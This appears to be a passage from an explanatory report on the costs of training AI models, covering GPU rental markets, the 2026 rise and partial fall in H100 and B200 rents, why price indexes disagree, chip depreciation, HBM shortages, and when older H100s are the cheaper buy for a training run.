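Ordinary cloud servers were a poor substitute because their networks were too slow for exchanging gradients. Cloud companies solved this by offering GPU servers with InfiniBand or similarly fast networks. In 2020, Microsoft announced a machine with 10,000 GPUs that it had built in its Azure cloud for OpenAI alone. Smaller companies could soon rent similar clusters, including from specialist providers known as neoclouds, such as CoreWeave.

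The largest developers now reserve entire sites. In October 2025, Amazon opened Project Rainier, with nearly half a million Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPUs. Anthropic also rents SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre for $1.25 billion a month. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX had struggled with latency and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. Such a site can still be valuable to a tenant who uses it by itself.

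Renting has made training possible for many more organisations, but mostly for models below the frontier. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 200,000 GPU-hours on GB200s. At $8 per GPU-hour, that costs $1.6 million, which a start-up or a well-funded university group might afford. The example run costs about 50 times as much.

Long contracts leave fewer chips for smaller customers to rent. SemiAnalysis reports that AI labs dominate deals of four to five years, which often cover 50 MW or more, and also renew contracts for their older H100 clusters. Those chips don't return to the market where smaller teams rent.

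### Why runs cost more while each FLOP got cheaper

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, while hardware delivered about 30% more FLOP per dollar each year. At those rates, the computation in each run would have grown about threefold a year. Epoch AI's separate estimate for frontier training is higher, at fivefold a year.

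Developers spent the savings, and much more, on larger runs. Scaling experiments over the past few years let them predict fairly reliably how much a model would improve with more computation, and investors were willing to pay for that computation. Larger runs also required larger machines, because developers didn't want to wait years for the results.

Chip-hours are only part of the cost of a new model. Epoch AI studied a few models closely and estimated that hardware made up 47–67% of their development cost, staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. The hardware share included experiments as well as the final run. If the example run costs $89 million, developing the model will therefore cost considerably more.

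### The rise in rents in 2026

One-year contracts for an H100 cost about $3 an hour in the second half of 2023, and by October 2025 SemiAnalysis put them at $1.70. By March 2026 the price had risen to $2.35, though until late 2025 most people in the industry had expected older chips to keep getting cheaper to rent. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand for AI agents, open-weight models, and image and video generation while new servers were scarce.

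Prices for newer chips rose much more. The investor Tunguz tracked the first part of the rise in Ornn's B200 index, and *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) gives the November figures. The last column multiplies each price by the example's 10.5 million GPU-hours.

| 2026 | B200, per hour | Example run |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | $2.31 | $24 million |
| Late April | $4.95 | $52 million |
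| Early September | $6.38 | $67 million |
| 8 November | About $9.95 | $104 million |
| 23 November | $9.07 | $95 million |
| Early December | $8.92 | $94 million |

The same training run therefore cost almost four times as much in December as in March. CoreWeave also raised its prices by 25% in July and then by another 10% (Insider Monkey's *CoreWeave Can Raise Prices Twice in Three Months*). For anyone who rents, the year's price rises cancelled several years of progress in FLOP per dollar.

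### Why the indexes disagree

SemiAnalysis' B200 index rose from $5.52 to $6.62 between September and December, while Ornn's rose from $6.38 to $8.92. Measures of H100 prices also differ. In mid-October, an index of completed rentals from neoclouds was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

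Price indexes differ partly because some use the prices customers paid and others use list prices. Large customers negotiate, so they often pay less than the list price. In a shortage, a list can also show a low price for machines that nobody can get. SemiAnalysis' composite H100 index stayed between $2.80 and $2.84 from October 2025 to March 2026, while prices for one-year contracts rose by 38% and on-demand H100s sold out.

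Indexes also mix their sources differently. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives large cloud companies more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces. It includes a survey of contract prices for the H100, but not for the B200. The index rejects sudden jumps and, when a source stops reporting, carries its old prices forward for a while. These rules make the index steadier but may delay its response to a real change.

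Finally, what a GPU-hour includes varies. In April, CCIR gave three hourly prices for an H100, from $2.69 to $6.52, depending on the network, the server and the provider's support. H100 price benchmarks are also new, and CF Benchmarks (2026) issued the first version of its own method only in July.

These indexes are better for following a trend than for setting a budget. The planners in the example need quotes for GPUs with at least 100 GB/s of network bandwidth each, on a contract of the right length.

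### How long a chip keeps its value

The owner's cost of $2.99 assumes the hardware is useful for five years. If it were useful for only three, the cost would be $4.18, and the break-even point against an $8 rent would rise from 37% to 52%. A six-year life would lower the cost to $2.69.

Before rents started rising, financial analysts criticised cloud companies for assuming that their chips would stay useful for six years. The rise has strengthened the companies' case. SemiAnalysis describes customers who renewed H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, some of them until 2028. DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that some multi-year renewals for that generation now cost twice the original price, though the article is machine-written and NVIDIA has an interest in the claim.

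Second-hand prices also suggest that H100s lose value more slowly than a five-year write-off assumes. Hashrate Index puts refurbished H100s at $30,750 each, 76% of the price of new ones. An H100 bought at the current new price of $40,555 and written off evenly over five years would have a book value of about $16,200 after three years. However, these are asking prices, and the age of the refurbished chips is unknown.

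Demand for inference may also extend the useful life of older chips. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a 2026 paper from Ornn, argues that demand for open-weight models has this effect. The cheapest suitable open model completed a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one, and anyone with rented GPUs can run it.

An owner can profitably keep an old chip running as long as it rents for more than the cost of its power and upkeep, which together come to well under a dollar an hour. But an owner who can't get more power may replace H100s while they are still profitable, because newer chips earn more per megawatt. If an H100 needs 1.4 kW with cooling and rents for $2.74 an hour, a megawatt of H100s earns about $2,000 an hour. A megawatt of GB300s, at $8 an hour each, would earn $3,800.

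### Price cuts in late 2026

In November, some prices began to fall. SpaceX cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. According to 钛媒体, Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, and SpaceX is offering them from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, or 23% below the market price. By 23 November, Ornn's indexes had fallen from their recent peaks by 8.8% for the B200, 16% for the H200 and 24% for the B300.

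The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, from the same outlet, cites brokers who say some start-ups reserved too much capacity. New US limits on remote access to chips by Chinese customers also lowered on-demand prices, though Ornn's head of markets called this a one-time drop.

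The cuts look more like the end of a spike than a collapse. The B200 index was still 40% higher in early December than three months earlier, and analysts at Silicon Data, another index company, had seen no sign of weaker demand. But *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) points out that token prices fell during the year while GPU rents rose. AI companies can't pay more for chips and charge less for their output indefinitely, so it isn't safe to assume that today's rents will last for five years.

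Large training runs may not benefit from the cuts. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote that deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer are getting cheaper, while tightly connected clusters are getting more expensive and the company's average price is rising (EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026)). Musk sells this capacity, so his claim needs support from actual contracts. It is still plausible, because surplus servers in different places can answer users' questions but can't train the example model together.

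### The cost and scarcity of HBM

Epoch AI has estimated that a B200 costs NVIDIA about $6,400 to make, with HBM accounting for nearly half. That estimate reflects memory prices before most of the 2026 increases. The HBM, at about $3,000, is a small share of the $68,000 that a buyer now pays per GPU for a B300 server. If the cost of that memory doubled and NVIDIA passed on only the increase, the owner's cost per GPU would rise by about 10 cents an hour, including interest and upkeep.

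An HBM shortage affects rents mainly by limiting how many accelerators NVIDIA and its competitors can make. A GPU can't work without its HBM, so a missing $3,000 part can hold up a sale worth many times more. HBM also competes with ordinary memory for factory space. Micron, one of the three main suppliers, has said that HBM needs about three times as much silicon wafer as ordinary memory for the same capacity. Making more HBM therefore leaves less ordinary memory for CPUs, phones and laptops.

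Servers also need ordinary memory. SemiAnalysis reports that contract prices for two common types were on track to reach four to five times their year-earlier level in the first quarter of 2026. Server makers then raised their prices by more than the memory had cost them, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters. These delays and cancellations kept GPUs off the rental market and helped push up the price of existing ones.

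More HBM alone would not end the shortage. SemiAnalysis also lists a lack of capacity at TSMC, which makes most AI chips. NVIDIA's reported plan to use shorter HBM stacks in Rubin's successor would spread the available memory over more chips, but each chip would hold less of a model.

### When a slower chip is the better buy

Renting H100s currently costs about as much per FLOP as renting the much newer GB200s. At 40% MFU, the example run needs 26.6 million H100-hours. At October's rent of $2.74 an hour, that comes to $73 million, compared with $84 million for GB200s at $8 an hour. SemiAnalysis also says that H100s can offer the best value for training. But the run would take 135 days on 8,192 H100s, and finishing in 54 days would require about 20,600.

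The older H100 has a much larger cost advantage when the network limits training speed. Suppose exchanging data takes 6 seconds per step on either machine and overlaps perfectly with the arithmetic. At 80% of peak, the arithmetic takes 6.0 seconds on 8,192 H100s and 2.4 seconds on as many GB200s, which would therefore spend 60% of their time waiting for data. Both machines need 6 seconds per step and 13.3 million GPU-hours for the run, which costs $36 million on H100s and $106 million on GB200s.

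This comparison favours the H100 because it assumes equal communication time. An H100 server joins only eight GPUs with fast links, and each GPU has less than half the memory of a GB200, so training may have to send more data over the slow network. The planners should also check whether they can buy more bandwidth for less than the idle time costs. With 100 GB/s per GPU, most of the gradient exchange in the example overlaps with computation, and the faster chip is worth paying for if the team needs the model soon.
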